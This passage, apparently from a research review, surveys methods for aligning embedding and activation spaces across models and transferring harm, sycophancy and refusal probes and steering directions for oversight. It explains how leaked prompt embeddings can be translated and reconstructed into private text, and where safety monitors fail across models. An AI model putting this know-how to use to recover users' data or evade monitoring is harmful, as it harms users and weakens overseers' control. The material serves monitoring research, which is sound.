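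To apply the method to language models, Bakker and Louizos used the angle instead of its cosine. They also joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector before measuring angles, so they did not have to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. They used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety. A new target requires no labels or fitting, but someone still has to run every anchor through it and record the activations. Monitoring the target itself also requires its activations on each new text.

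### Vectors without any pairs

The distances between vectors within each model can be enough to align two models' vectors, even without any text that both models have processed. Suppose each model's vectors form three clusters. In one model, clusters A and B are 3 apart, B and C are 4, and A and C are 5. In the other, P and Q are 5 apart, Q and R are 3, and P and R are 4. The only matching that preserves these distances pairs A with Q, B with R and C with P. If all the distances were equal, all six possible matchings would fit equally well.

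Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, make the same point about symmetry. Their method rotates one cloud of points until its dense regions lie on the other's. They used the resulting rotation to join the first half of one image classifier to the second half of another. The combined classifier was 96.6% accurate on handwritten digits, compared with 96.8% using a Procrustes rotation fitted on pairs. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, the accuracies were 31.2% and 34.5%. For richer spaces, including word vectors, the method often still needed some anchors.

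*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, the best-known method for translating embeddings of whole texts. It is designed for someone who has a database of vectors from an unknown encoder, without the encoder or the texts, but who can run a different encoder on other texts. Vec2vec uses two small networks for each encoder. One maps the encoder's vectors into a shared latent space, and the other maps latent vectors back into the encoder's own space. To translate a vector, vec2vec maps it into the latent space with the first encoder's network, then out with the second's.

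Four kinds of loss train these networks:

- **Adversarial loss.** Further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them. Another pair of discriminators does the same in the latent space.
- **Reconstruction loss.** A vector that goes into the latent space and back to its own encoder's space should come out unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** A vector translated into the other space and back should also return to where it started. With F₁ and F₂ as the two translations, the loss is the average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², plus the same for the other direction.
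- **Vector space preservation.** The relationships between pairs of vectors should stay consistent across the translation.

A translator could satisfy the first three losses and still be wrong. If it swapped the regions for cooking and tax, its output could still look genuine, and translating back could undo the swap. But cooking would then be at the wrong distance from everything else, which the fourth loss penalises. On one pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues removed the cycle loss, the preservation loss and the latent discriminators one at a time, and each removal reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

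Vec2vec was trained on two separate sets of a million short Wikipedia passages and tested in batches of 8,192 texts. A match counts as correct if the translated vector is closer to the second encoder's vector for the same text than to its vector for any other text in the batch. Across the 20 ordered pairs of five encoders, 82% to 100% of matches were correct, and the average cosine similarity between the translated and true vectors ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

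Six of those pairs are less impressive because they link three encoders that started from the same model, BERT. Their vectors already matched in 99% to 100% of cases without translation. For the other 14 pairs, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, so vec2vec found an alignment. But vec2vec was hard to train. In a test of 15 random starts with a limited training budget, all but one run succeeded between related encoders, and only three succeeded between unrelated ones. A full run took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

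Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gets the same result with almost nothing but rotations:

1. Centre each collection and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each collection into 20 clusters. Match the clusters across models by looking for the pairing that makes their similarities to one another agree best, as with the triangle above. Do this 30 times, because single attempts are unreliable.
3. Use the matched clusters as anchors and give every vector a relative representation.
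4. Pair each vector in the first collection with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the second, and fit a Procrustes rotation to these rough pairs.
5. Apply the map, find the nearest neighbours again in the second model's own space, refit, and blend the new map with the old one. Repeat 50 to 100 times.
6. Correct the map once more with 500 larger groups in place of single vectors.

With about 26,000 texts per encoder, this takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and correctly matches 96% to 100% of texts on the same 20 pairs. A linear map does as well as vec2vec's deep networks, which is the strongest evidence here that these embedding spaces are close to rotations of one another.

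Translation can still be less accurate when it is learned without pairs. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied mini-vec2vec to vectors they had computed from brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Given one person's vector for a photograph, the rotation learned without pairs identified another person's vector for the same photograph among 515 candidates 78% of the time. The rate was 88% for a Procrustes rotation fitted on pairs and 89% for ridge regression.

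### What leaked vectors reveal

If a company stores its users' prompts as vectors, a leak of those vectors could expose the prompts. Several methods can reconstruct text from vectors, but they need access to the encoder that produced them. An attacker without that access can translate the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder they do have, then apply those methods there.

Jha and colleagues tried this on tweets, medical records and 50 emails from the energy company Enron. They first compared each translated vector with vectors for a list of labels. For tweets, with 19 possible topics, the closest label was correct 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as when the tweet and the labels went through the same encoder. They then reconstructed the texts from the translated vectors and asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. With the best pair of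 encoders for each dataset, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the email reconstructions and 67% of the tweet reconstructions did. The reconstructions were garbled, but some contained names, dates, financial details and lunch orders.

"Any information" is a lenient criterion, and 50 emails is a small sample. The attacker also needs many vectors from the unknown encoder. vec2vec matched 81% of texts with 50,000 vectors, but only 1% with 10,000. Still, a busy service could easily store 50,000, and mini-vec2vec can now do the translation with little compute. Anyone who runs a prompt filter on embeddings should protect the vectors as carefully as the prompts.

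### The strong Platonic hypothesis

Jha and colleagues present vec2vec as evidence for what they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The original hypothesis describes a trend towards similar representations. The strong version holds that networks "trained with the same objective and modality" converge on a universal latent space, even when their data and architectures differ, and that it is possible to learn to translate between their representations without matched pairs.

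The quoted condition excludes the case an overseer cares about, because an embedding model and a chat model have different objectives even though both process text. All the models in the vec2vec experiments are embedding models, mostly small ones of 109 to 278 million parameters that learned to give related texts similar vectors. The most distant text model was a four-billion-parameter embedding model built on Qwen3, a language model. Vec2vec matched 88% to 92% of texts between it and a small encoder, in batches of 1,024, which shows that the method can work on a modern language-model backbone after contrastive training. Neither vec2vec nor mini-vec2vec has been shown to work on the activations of a language model that generates text.

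Results were much weaker when the models' training differed more. For CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, between 0% and 72% of matches were correct, depending on the other model and the direction of translation. CLIP embedded the same texts as the other models, so the modality of the test doesn't explain the weaker results.

A translation that preserves all distances exactly also preserves concepts, since a probe then carries over perfectly. The reported scores fall short of that, and both can be excellent even when the translation has lost a concept.

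The earlier target has ten ordinary directions and a low-variance eleventh for harm. A translator could get the ten exactly right and always set harm to zero. The cosine between a translated vector and the true one would then be √(10/10.1), or 0.995. The squared distance between them would be 0.1, while the squared distance to a random other text would average about 20, so practically every translated vector would still be closest to its own text's true vector. Both scores would be nearly perfect, even though no probe could recover harm from the translated vectors.

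Cosine can also be high for unrelated texts, because in many encoders all vectors share a large common component, which Dar puts at 30% to 70% of a vector's length. On one pair of encoders, the method that Jha and colleagues compared with vec2vec had the same average cosine as vec2vec, 0.83, but got no matches right. On another pair, when they moved from Wikipedia passages to medical records, the cosine fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, while correct matches fell from 95% to 8%. Mini-vec2vec removes the common component, so its cosines are lower, between 0.49 and 0.71, even where its matches are better.

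Matching is the better test, but it mostly measures whether a translator can tell a text from thousands of unrelated ones. The brain scans show that this takes little shared geometry. For two of the participants, matching a vector from one viewing of a photograph against those from another viewing identified the same photograph 98% to 99% of the time, though the correlation between the two sets of distances was only about 0.6.

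The medical records are the closest thing to a direct test of fine-grained concepts. Each record has labels from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions, and Jha and colleagues counted a success if any of the ten closest descriptions was correct. The success rate was 76% to 100% with a single encoder, but 9% to 36% after translation between unrelated encoders. Translation even preserved some diseases that never appeared in its training data, but it lost most of the detail. Harmful intent is probably a fine distinction, more like a specific diagnosis than the topic of a tweet. A translator trained on medical text might do better, and nobody has yet tested translation on requests that differ only in harm.

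### Stitching

Another way to test a map is to see whether the receiving model can use its output. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, the receiver, through a small trained layer. If the combined network is as accurate as the receiver alone, they usually conclude that the two networks represent similar information.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted a linear map plus a shift from one language model's final vectors to another's, then fed the mapped vectors to the second model's output layer. For some pairs of models, this combination could write text. The quality of the text depended on how much the two models' token vocabularies overlapped, and it fell sharply when the first model was too small.

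Stitching can succeed even when the two models represent unrelated things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) joined a sender trained on plain patches of colour to a receiver trained to recognise handwritten digits. After they trained the joining layer on the colour patches, the combined model sorted ten colours into the ten digit classes with 100% accuracy, while the receiver alone had 99% accuracy on digits. Ten clusters of random noise also worked in place of the sender. The joining layer only had to move each cluster to a region that the receiver assigns to a different digit.

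This happens because the training rewards correct answers regardless of which vectors produce them. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already suspected this when they found they could feed a sender's late layers into a receiver's much earlier ones. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that the joining layer can produce vectors unlike any the receiver normally computes, and proposes fitting the layer to the receiver's own vectors instead. For a linear layer, this is the least-squares problem from the start of this section. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* instead attributes the failure to the fact that stitching doesn't account for which input changes each model ignores.

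The same problem arises when someone fits a map from an encoder to a target by rewarding correct harm labels. If the encoder responds to violent vocabulary and the target responds to intent, a flexible map can still translate the encoder's "violent" into the target's "harmful" and score well on texts where violent words and harmful intent occur together. Fitting the map to the target's actual activations is safer, and testing it on harmless texts that contain violent words is even safer.

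### What each method needs from the target

| Method | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression, Procrustes | Activations on the anchors, once |
| Relative representations | Activations on the anchors, once; also on each new text, to monitor the target itself |
| vec2vec, mini-vec2vec | Tens of thousands of vectors, for unknown texts |
| Stitching, steering | The ability to run the target from altered activations |

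Every method in the table requires vectors from inside the target. Unpaired methods don't need the texts that produced those vectors. This helps a thief with a stolen database but rarely an overseer, who can usually choose the texts if the developer provides activations at all. With paired methods, an overseer needs the target's activations only while fitting and testing the map, so a developer could run a few thousand anchor texts once and share the activations. Like a probe, the map would need refitting after each update to the model.

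Someone with text-only access can't fit a map into the target's representation space because they have no activations from the target. Embedding the prompts or the target's replies only produces the encoder's vectors for that text. An embedding model sold by the target's developer doesn't help either. A customer could easily fit a map into the space of Gemini Embedding 2, but that is not the space Gemini uses internally.

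The outsider then has two options. The first is to fit a map from the encoder to an open model and assume that the closed target resembles the open one. The Procrustes distance between the open model and the target limits the possible error, but measuring it also requires the target's activations. The second is to fit a probe on the encoder's vectors to predict the target's recorded behaviour. The probe's labels come from the target, although it cannot locate anything inside the target. For example, an overseer can send a closed model a few hundred requests of a new kind and learn how often it complies, which cannot be established by studying an open model.

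## Reusing a concept detector on a different model

With a map or a set of shared anchors, a researcher can train a harm probe on one language model, the source, and run it on another without any labels from the second. The usual way to score such a transferred probe is to compare it with a native probe, which the researcher trains on the target itself:

above-chance retention = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

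If the native probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the transferred one 0.82, retention is 0.32/0.40, or 80%.

A transferred probe comes from another model but takes the target's activations as input, so unlike an outside encoder it can respond to a state of the target. The source models in these experiments are also generative language models, not embedding models. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about outside encoders. If harm probes did not transfer even between two chat models, an outside encoder would be unlikely to stand in for the target's concepts.

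### Probes on anchor distances

Bakker and Louizos describe each text by its angles to shared anchors, computed from all of a model's layers at once. They trained linear probes on these descriptions in one model and applied them unchanged to other models. For trivia and safety, they used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each in turn as the target. Several of the six solved too few maths problems, so maths had its own pool of four models. For each target, they picked the source probe that did best on the other source models, and used the target's labels only for scoring.

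| What the probe predicts | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option the model will choose (trivia) | 0.995–1.00 | 0.983–0.999 | 99.1% |
| The correct option (trivia) | 0.841–0.994 | 0.731–0.993 | 90.7% |
| Whether prompt and reply are unsafe | 0.949 and 0.875 | 0.864 and 0.836 | 85.0% |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

The maths probe uses only the first 128 tokens of a solution. After transfer, it did as well as an ordinary probe trained on each target model's raw activations, which scored 0.779. Transfer requires the anchors. Probes copied directly between the raw activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same width and depth.

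The label that transferred best was the option the model will choose. This is a model-behaviour label, so such labels can transfer to a different model. But the probe reads the activation just before the model writes "A" or "B", and being about to write a particular letter may be one of the easiest states to detect in any model. An outside encoder that processes only the question has no such state.

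Some transfers also failed completely, which the averages don't show. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes from all five other models performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although that model's own probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of the six models on these questions, and across the trivia tasks, transfer was generally worse to models that answered fewer questions correctly. A probe trained on a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe, but transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance.

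The clearest failure is on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that was not in either pool. The transferred maths probe scored 0.524, while probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785. A linear probe could therefore read the information, but the rule learned on other models didn't work on this one. Trivia probes transferred to the same model with an average AUROC of 0.944, so the failure is specific to the task. Bakker and Louizos suggest the cause could be that GPT-OSS sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, but they can't separate this from other differences in design and training.

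Safety probes transferred unevenly to models outside the pool. On prompts from the Toxic-chat dataset, the AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS. The figures were lower on BeaverTails prompts, but very uncertain because only 1% to 5% of these models' replies were unsafe. An overseer without labels from the new target could not directly detect such a failure, and could not have predicted it from good results on five earlier models.

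Probes transfer less well when the dataset changes along with the model. In that setting, safety probes trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 on Toxic-chat, and probes trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.796 on BeaverTails. Poor anchor coverage may be part of the reason, since the Toxic-chat prompts, which come from real conversations, lay farther from the BeaverTails anchors.

### A rotation fitted on neutral sentences

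Alpman and Altun tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. For each pair, they ran 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through both models, fitted a Procrustes rotation between the activations, and used it to rotate the source model's probe into the target model's space. They did not choose the sentences for any connection to harm.

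The table shows median results for difference-of-means probes. The AUROCs come from the 12 pairs among the first four models, and the last column covers the 18 pairs that include Llama or OLMo.

| Task | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Retention, first 12 pairs | Retention, 18 added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe request, or a safe one that sounds dangerous (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
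| Hard or easy maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The labels in the first three rows are clearly input-property labels. Whether an answer is true also doesn't depend on the target model, but it does depend on facts outside the text, which different models may have learned to different degrees. This may be why TruthfulQA transfers less well.

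When the native probe is nearly perfect, retention can be high despite a real loss. Sadeghi and Becker, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, calculate that at a native AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, a probe can lose a third of the separation between the two groups and still have a retention of about 85%. Recall shows the loss more clearly. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms on XSTest, Alpman and Altun's transferred probes caught 81.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 86.0% for native probes, which is still a small loss.

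A native probe can match a transferred one with at most four labelled examples on XSTest, about 20 on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 on maths. Someone who has the target's activations and the original labelled texts can train a new probe, as Alpman and Altun recommend. Transfer is useful mainly when the owner of the texts has deleted them or can't share them.

Several changes improved transfer without adding target labels. Averaging the rotated probes from several model families closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap on XSTest, TruthfulQA and maths. Replacing SQuAD sentences with unlabelled texts similar to the test data raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.806 to 0.857 over all 30 pairs, though these texts also used the same question template as the test.

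Alpman and Altun also compared their rotation with Bakker and Louizos's method, using 600 SQuAD anchors for both. Across the four tasks, the typical AUROC was 0.878 for rotated difference-of-means probes and 0.712 for logistic probes on anchor angles, the form that Bakker and Louizos used. Part of this gap comes from the type of probe, but the rotation also scored higher when both methods used logistic probes (by 0.108) or difference-of-means probes (by 0.190). The comparison may still put the anchor method at a disadvantage, because Bakker and Louizos drew their anchors from each task's own dataset, not from neutral text.

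### Splitting the sycophancy loss

Sycophancy is harder to transfer because the label depends on whether the target flips to the user's answer. Alpman and Altun tested this on 12 pairs of four models. On all 300 test prompts, native difference-of-means probes averaged 0.78 and transferred ones 0.71. To find out why, they computed four AUROCs for each pair:

- a: the source's probe on the source's activations, scored against the source's flips
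- b: the same scores, compared with the target's flips
- c: the transferred probe on the target's activations, scored against the target's flips
- d: the target's native probe, scored against the target's flips

The loss then splits into three terms:

d − c = (d − a) + (a − b) + (b − c)

The term d − a measures how much easier one model's flips are to predict than the other's. It averages to zero here because every model is a source as often as it is a target. The term a − b is the drop caused by label disagreement. Alpman and Altun count b − c as lost direction.

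| Prompts and probe | a | b | c | d | Share from labels | Share from direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User contradicts both models, difference of means | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.913 | 98% | 2% |
| User contradicts both models, logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 0.907 | 51% | 49% |
| All 300 prompts, difference of means | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 0.781 | 31% | 69% |
| All 300 prompts, logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 0.822 | 64% | 36% |

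In the first row, 98% of the loss comes from the models flipping on different prompts, and Alpman and Altun conclude that the direction itself transferred well there. That share is uncertain, because the prompts cover only 32 claims and the 95% interval for the direction term runs from −0.045 to 0.043. At the upper end, lost direction would account for over a third of the 0.115 gap.

In that row, b and c are nearly equal, so the transferred probe predicts the target's flips no better from the target's activations (c) than the source probe does from the source's activations alone (b). The target's activations did contain a better signal, since the native probe scored 0.913. A likely explanation is that the rotation carried the source's direction over faithfully, but that this direction mostly picks up features of the prompt that both models encode. Training a probe to detect what makes the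 target flip would require the target's flips as labels.

An overseer who uses a surrogate's score to predict what a closed target will do is in the position of b, and is fully exposed to errors from label disagreement.

Another behaviour label transferred better. Sadeghi and Becker labelled questions about obscure facts by whether a model answered correctly in any of six attempts. Pairs of models agreed moderately on which questions they never answered correctly, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the sycophancy prompts in which the user contradicted both models. Transferred probes retained 89% to 96%. These results suggest that a behaviour label transfers better when the models behave more alike, though they cover only two cases.

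### Why a better fit can transfer worse

Like ridge regression, every more flexible map that Alpman and Altun tried fit activations better than a rotation did but transferred probes less well. This pattern persisted when they raised the number of anchors from 600 to 20,000. The table gives the results with 20,000.

| Map | Variance explained on new neutral sentences | Cosine between transferred and native probe | AUROC, four tasks |
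|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 23% | 0.43 | 0.891 |
| Rotation times one constant | 41% | 0.43 | 0.891 |
| Rotation plus neural correction | 56% | 0.13 | 0.877 |
| Neural network | 63% | 0.07 | 0.852 |
| Ridge regression | 66% | 0.09 | 0.871 |
| Kernel ridge (a nonlinear version) | 66% | 0.14 | 0.875 |

The first two rows already separate fit from transfer. Multiplying the rotation by a constant nearly doubles the variance it explains, but it multiplies every probe score by the same constant, so the ranking of texts and the AUROC stay the same. The losses in the other rows come about in several steps:

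1. The map takes the target's activation and estimates the source's activation, which the source's probe then reads. Fitting minimises the squared error on neutral sentences, which vary mostly along a quarter of the directions, so errors along the others cost very little.
2. Ridge regression, which shrinks low-variance directions most, kept 88% of the size of the top quarter of directions and 12% of the bottom quarter. The neural maps have no explicit formula for this, but squared error also rewards them for guessing close to the average wherever the activation is hard to predict.
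3. Part of the probe depends on the compressed directions. About 20% of the squared weight of the TruthfulQA probe and 40% of that of the maths probe lay outside the top quarter. After the map, those parts count for much less and the probe in effect points somewhere else.
4. The variation that remains along the strong directions includes differences between texts that have nothing to do with the concept. The distance between the two groups' average scores shrinks relative to the spread within each group. This ratio averaged 2.17 for the rotation and 1.96 for ridge regression.

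For example, suppose a probe has 60% of its squared weight on a strong direction and 40% on a weak one, so its weights are 0.77 and 0.63. Hard and easy problems differ by 1 along each direction. Within each group, the standard deviation is 1 along the strong direction and 0.5 along the weak one. If the variation is independent and bell-shaped, the probe's AUROC is 0.88. Ridge regression multiplies the weights by 0.88 and 0.12, leaving 0.68 and 0.08. The AUROC falls to 0.78 because the probe now gives little weight to the weak direction, which varies less within each group and so separates hard from easy problems better.

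A rotation can't shrink one direction relative to another, so it gives a full-sized estimate even where the source's activation is hard to predict, and that estimate is often wrong. This makes its squared error larger, but the rotation keeps the balance between the parts of the probe, at least within the directions the anchors cover.

This happens because the map is fitted closely to irrelevant text. Alpman and Altun used ridge regression to predict the source probe's score directly from the target's activation. This did 0.034 worse than the rotation on SQuAD anchors, but the two methods tied, at 0.903 and 0.902, on unlabelled texts from each task's own domain. If the anchors vary along the concept, a map that fits them closely has to preserve it.

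*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support. They tried to transfer thousands of concepts at once, starting with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero at a time. Each number tends to correspond to something describable, such as chess terms or dreams, and an automated method had already labelled them. The researchers ran 500,000 texts through this "concept atlas" and through other models, then fitted maps between the atlas and those models.

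When a rotation carried a concept direction from the atlas into another model, the direction picked out the texts that activate the concept in the atlas with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. Linear regression gave 0.73 to 0.81. The gap was far larger in a search task, which used a description of a concept in atlas terms to find the right unit in a Llama model. The score was the average of one divided by the rank of the right unit, so 1 is perfect. The rotation scored 0.97 and linear regression 0.03, close to guessing. Regression did fairly well on this task with 10,000 training texts but got worse with more, so a shortage of data was not the problem here either.

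A rotation is a sensible default, but it doesn't always transfer probes better than ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker fitted both on the same 12,800 neutral texts, and the two methods transferred truthfulness and sentiment probes about equally well in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, both for sentiment with Gemma 3 as the target, ridge regression retained 86% and 91%, while the rotation retained 57% and 76%.

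### Why difference-of-means probes transfer well

The type of probe mattered more than the map for some tasks. Alpman and Altun varied a probe parameter, γ, from 0.001 (nearly full adjustment for the spread within each group) to 1 (the plain difference of means). Retention on the first 12 pairs rose from 28% to 86% on TruthfulQA, from 48% to 95% on maths, from 88% to 99% on XSTest and from 94.5% to 99.5% on hh-rlhf.

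The adjustment gives extra weight to directions along which texts within each group vary little. This often helps within one model, but it causes two kinds of problems when the detector is reused on a different model.

One is sampling noise. Alpman and Altun split each training set in half and trained a probe on each half, using the same model. At γ = 0.3, the cosine between the two adjusted probes was only 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for the difference of means. Much of the adjusted probe's direction did not reproduce even within the same model.

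The low-variance directions also match less well between models. Alpman and Altun measured how well each of the source model's directions lined up with its rotated counterpart in the target model. High-variance directions lined up better in all 120 combinations of model pair and task.

Two other predictions failed. The first was that logistic probes transfer worse because they put weight outside the directions that the anchors cover, but the share of weight inside those directions was unrelated to retention. The second was that the advantage of the difference of means would shrink as the source's training set grew, but the results did not meet the paper's criterion on any of the four tasks. With γ fixed at 0.1 on TruthfulQA, increasing the training set from 30 to 300 examples raised the native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62, because the extra examples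 taught the probe details specific to the source.

Tuning a probe on the source model can make it perform worse on the target. On XSTest, logistic probes with the settings that worked best on the source scored 0.91 after transfer, while the difference of means, which has no settings to tune, scored 0.97.

The difference of means is not always the better choice. When Alpman and Altun trained probes on one dataset of prompt injections (instructions to the model hidden inside other text) and tested them on another, logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.835, against 0.781 for the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker found a more serious problem in Gemma 3, where the difference of means had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment on the model's own activations. A probe that gave roughly equal weight to the measured covariance and to equal variance in every direction (γ = 0.5)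 scored 0.97 to 0.98. They attribute the low scores to the difference of means lying mostly along directions that don't carry the concept. It therefore helps to check that a difference-of-means probe works on the source model before transferring it.

### Steering with a transferred direction

An overseer mainly wants to read a concept, but using a direction to change behaviour is a stricter test of whether it matters in the target model. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tested both reading and changing behaviour with one method. They took five models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families and ten "behavioural axes", including refusal, toxicity and sentiment. For each axis, they computed the difference of means in each source model and its cosine with each of 300 shared anchors, then averaged each anchor's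 cosine over the source models. To rebuild the direction in a new model, they added up that model's own anchor vectors, each weighted by its average cosine.

The lists for the same axis had an average cosine of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between these four and Gemma 2. Transferred probes had a mean AUROC of 0.95 on the four models and 0.74 on Gemma. A classifier that picked which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to was right 83% of the time on the four and 16% on Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing.

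Some of these figures are probably inflated. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise the cosine across families, so 0.79 is a favourable case. For four of the ten axes, they also took the positive and negative examples from different datasets. The toxicity axis, for instance, contrasts toxic online comments with news articles, which a probe could separate by style alone. The AUROC on that axis was nearly 1. It averaged 0.77 on the emotion axis, which contrasts angry and joyful texts from a single dataset.

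The name "refusal axis" can also mislead, because the axis was defined using requests labeled harmful or harmless, not records of whether a model refused them. Still, it affected refusals when Kim and Han rebuilt it in Mistral from the other four models and added it to Mistral's activations. Changing the added direction from strongly negative to strongly positive raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on prompts like those that defined the axis, and by 43 and 46 points on two other sets of prompts. A random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the harm direction the models share is connected to refusal in Mistral.

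Puri and colleagues could also use their atlas directions to steer models. When they pushed several layers of a Llama model along these directions at once, the share of texts expressing the intended concept rose by 85% of the possible increase, compared with about 2% for random directions. In GPT-2 and a small Qwen model, where they pushed one layer, the share rose by about 24% of the possible increase. Oozeer and colleagues had already transferred steering vectors across model families in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). Bakker and Louizos point out that this approach requires fitting a separate mapping for every pair of models.

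Most of these experiments don't show whether reading or steering transfers better, because they don't measure both on the same scale. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two directly in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. With a map that isn't a rotation, the two uses need different formulas. A steering direction is a displacement, so it goes forward through the map from source to target. A probe w assigns the score w·h to an activation h of the source. If M maps the target's activations to the source's, then

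w·h_source ≈ w·(M h_target + b) = (Mᵀw)·h_target + constant

so the probe to use in the target is Mᵀw, which requires the map in the opposite direction. When Sadeghi and Becker put probes through the steering formula instead, retention in Gemma fell to between −10% and 17%. A rotation avoids the issue because both formulas then give the same vector.

With the correct formulas, transferred probes retained 81% to 91% of the performance of the target's own probes, while transferred steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions. Probes transferred better than steering directions in 11 of 12 cases, or 9 of 12 on a scale that corrects for nearly perfect AUROCs. Part of the difference may come from the maps, which fitted neutral text much better than text about the concepts. The results still suggest that a surrogate is a better guide to what a target encodes than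 to how the target uses it.

Gemma models stand out in several of these studies. Gemma 2 was the outlier in Kim and Han's study. On Gemma 3, safety transfer was weak in Bakker and Louizos's tests, and the difference of means was nearly useless in Sadeghi and Becker's. But the two Gemma 4 models that Alpman and Altun tested were not unusual, with XSTest scores of about 0.97. It is unclear whether this is due to the newer models or the different method.

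### What "the same concept" means here

On MATH-500, Alpman and Altun found that rotated probes retained about 95% of the above-chance AUROC even though they were nearly at right angles to the native probes (cosine of about 0.13). Both results can hold because cosine compares all the coordinates of two directions, while AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the test texts.

Two probes can make the same mistakes even when their weights have a low cosine similarity. Suppose each maths problem is represented by three numbers, and the third is the same for every problem in the test. Probes with weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 7.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.13, but their scores differ only by a constant, so they rank all the problems identically.

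Suppose instead that the first two numbers are separate clues to difficulty, such as technical vocabulary and the number of conditions. Each averages 1 for hard problems and 0 for easy ones, with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.9. A probe that reads only the first clue and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of 0, and both have an AUROC of 0.78, close to that of the real probes. But with a threshold of 0.5, each probe misses 29% of the hard problems, and each also misses only 29% of the hard problems that the other misses.

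The probes arguably detect the same concept in the first case, but in the second they detect different things that happen to go with the same label. A researcher can't distinguish these cases using cosine similarity or AUROC, and would have to compare the two probes' scores text by text.

Noise explains only part of the low cosine. Alpman and Altun corrected for the instability of each probe and for directions that 600 anchors don't cover, so a corrected cosine of 1 would mean that the models have the same direction. For the difference of means on the first 12 pairs, the corrected cosine was 0.63 on hh-rlhf, 0.51 on XSTest, 0.37 on TruthfulQA and 0.21 on maths, where the estimate rests on few examples. The two models' directions differ even for harmful requests, where transfer is almost perfect.

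A direction taken from another model can steer the target correctly without resembling the target's own direction. Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, where the directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-of-means direction. They still produced 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's direction. Gemma's direction is a poor standard for comparison because so much of it is unrelated to sentiment.

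Successful transfer is therefore evidence only that the target's activations contain something, roughly where the map predicts, that separates the same labelled texts. That may be enough for a filter that has to recognise harmful requests. It doesn't establish that the target has the same concept in the sense that matters for tracking, because the two readings may still disagree on texts that the target misreads.

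## Harm in the text and harm as the target represents it

Most of the harm probes in these transfer experiments were trained on prompts that people had labelled harmful or harmless. But "harm" can mean at least four things: the text has a harmful topic, such as theft or poison; complying with the request would help somebody do damage; the target's activations represent the request as harmful; or the target refuses the request. A detector that is good at one of these may be poor at another.

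The first two give input-property labels. Refusal gives a model-behaviour label, which anyone who can read the target's replies can record. The target's judgement is the hardest to get at from outside, because it isn't in the text and the replies are an unreliable guide to it. For an imagined target, the four could come apart like this:

| Request | Harmful topic | Harmful request | Target judges it harmful | Target refuses |
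|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to steal a car in a video game | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| How to poison a neighbour's dog, disguised as a scene in a novel | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How to poison a neighbour's dog, asked plainly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same plain question, after someone has trained the target to comply | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

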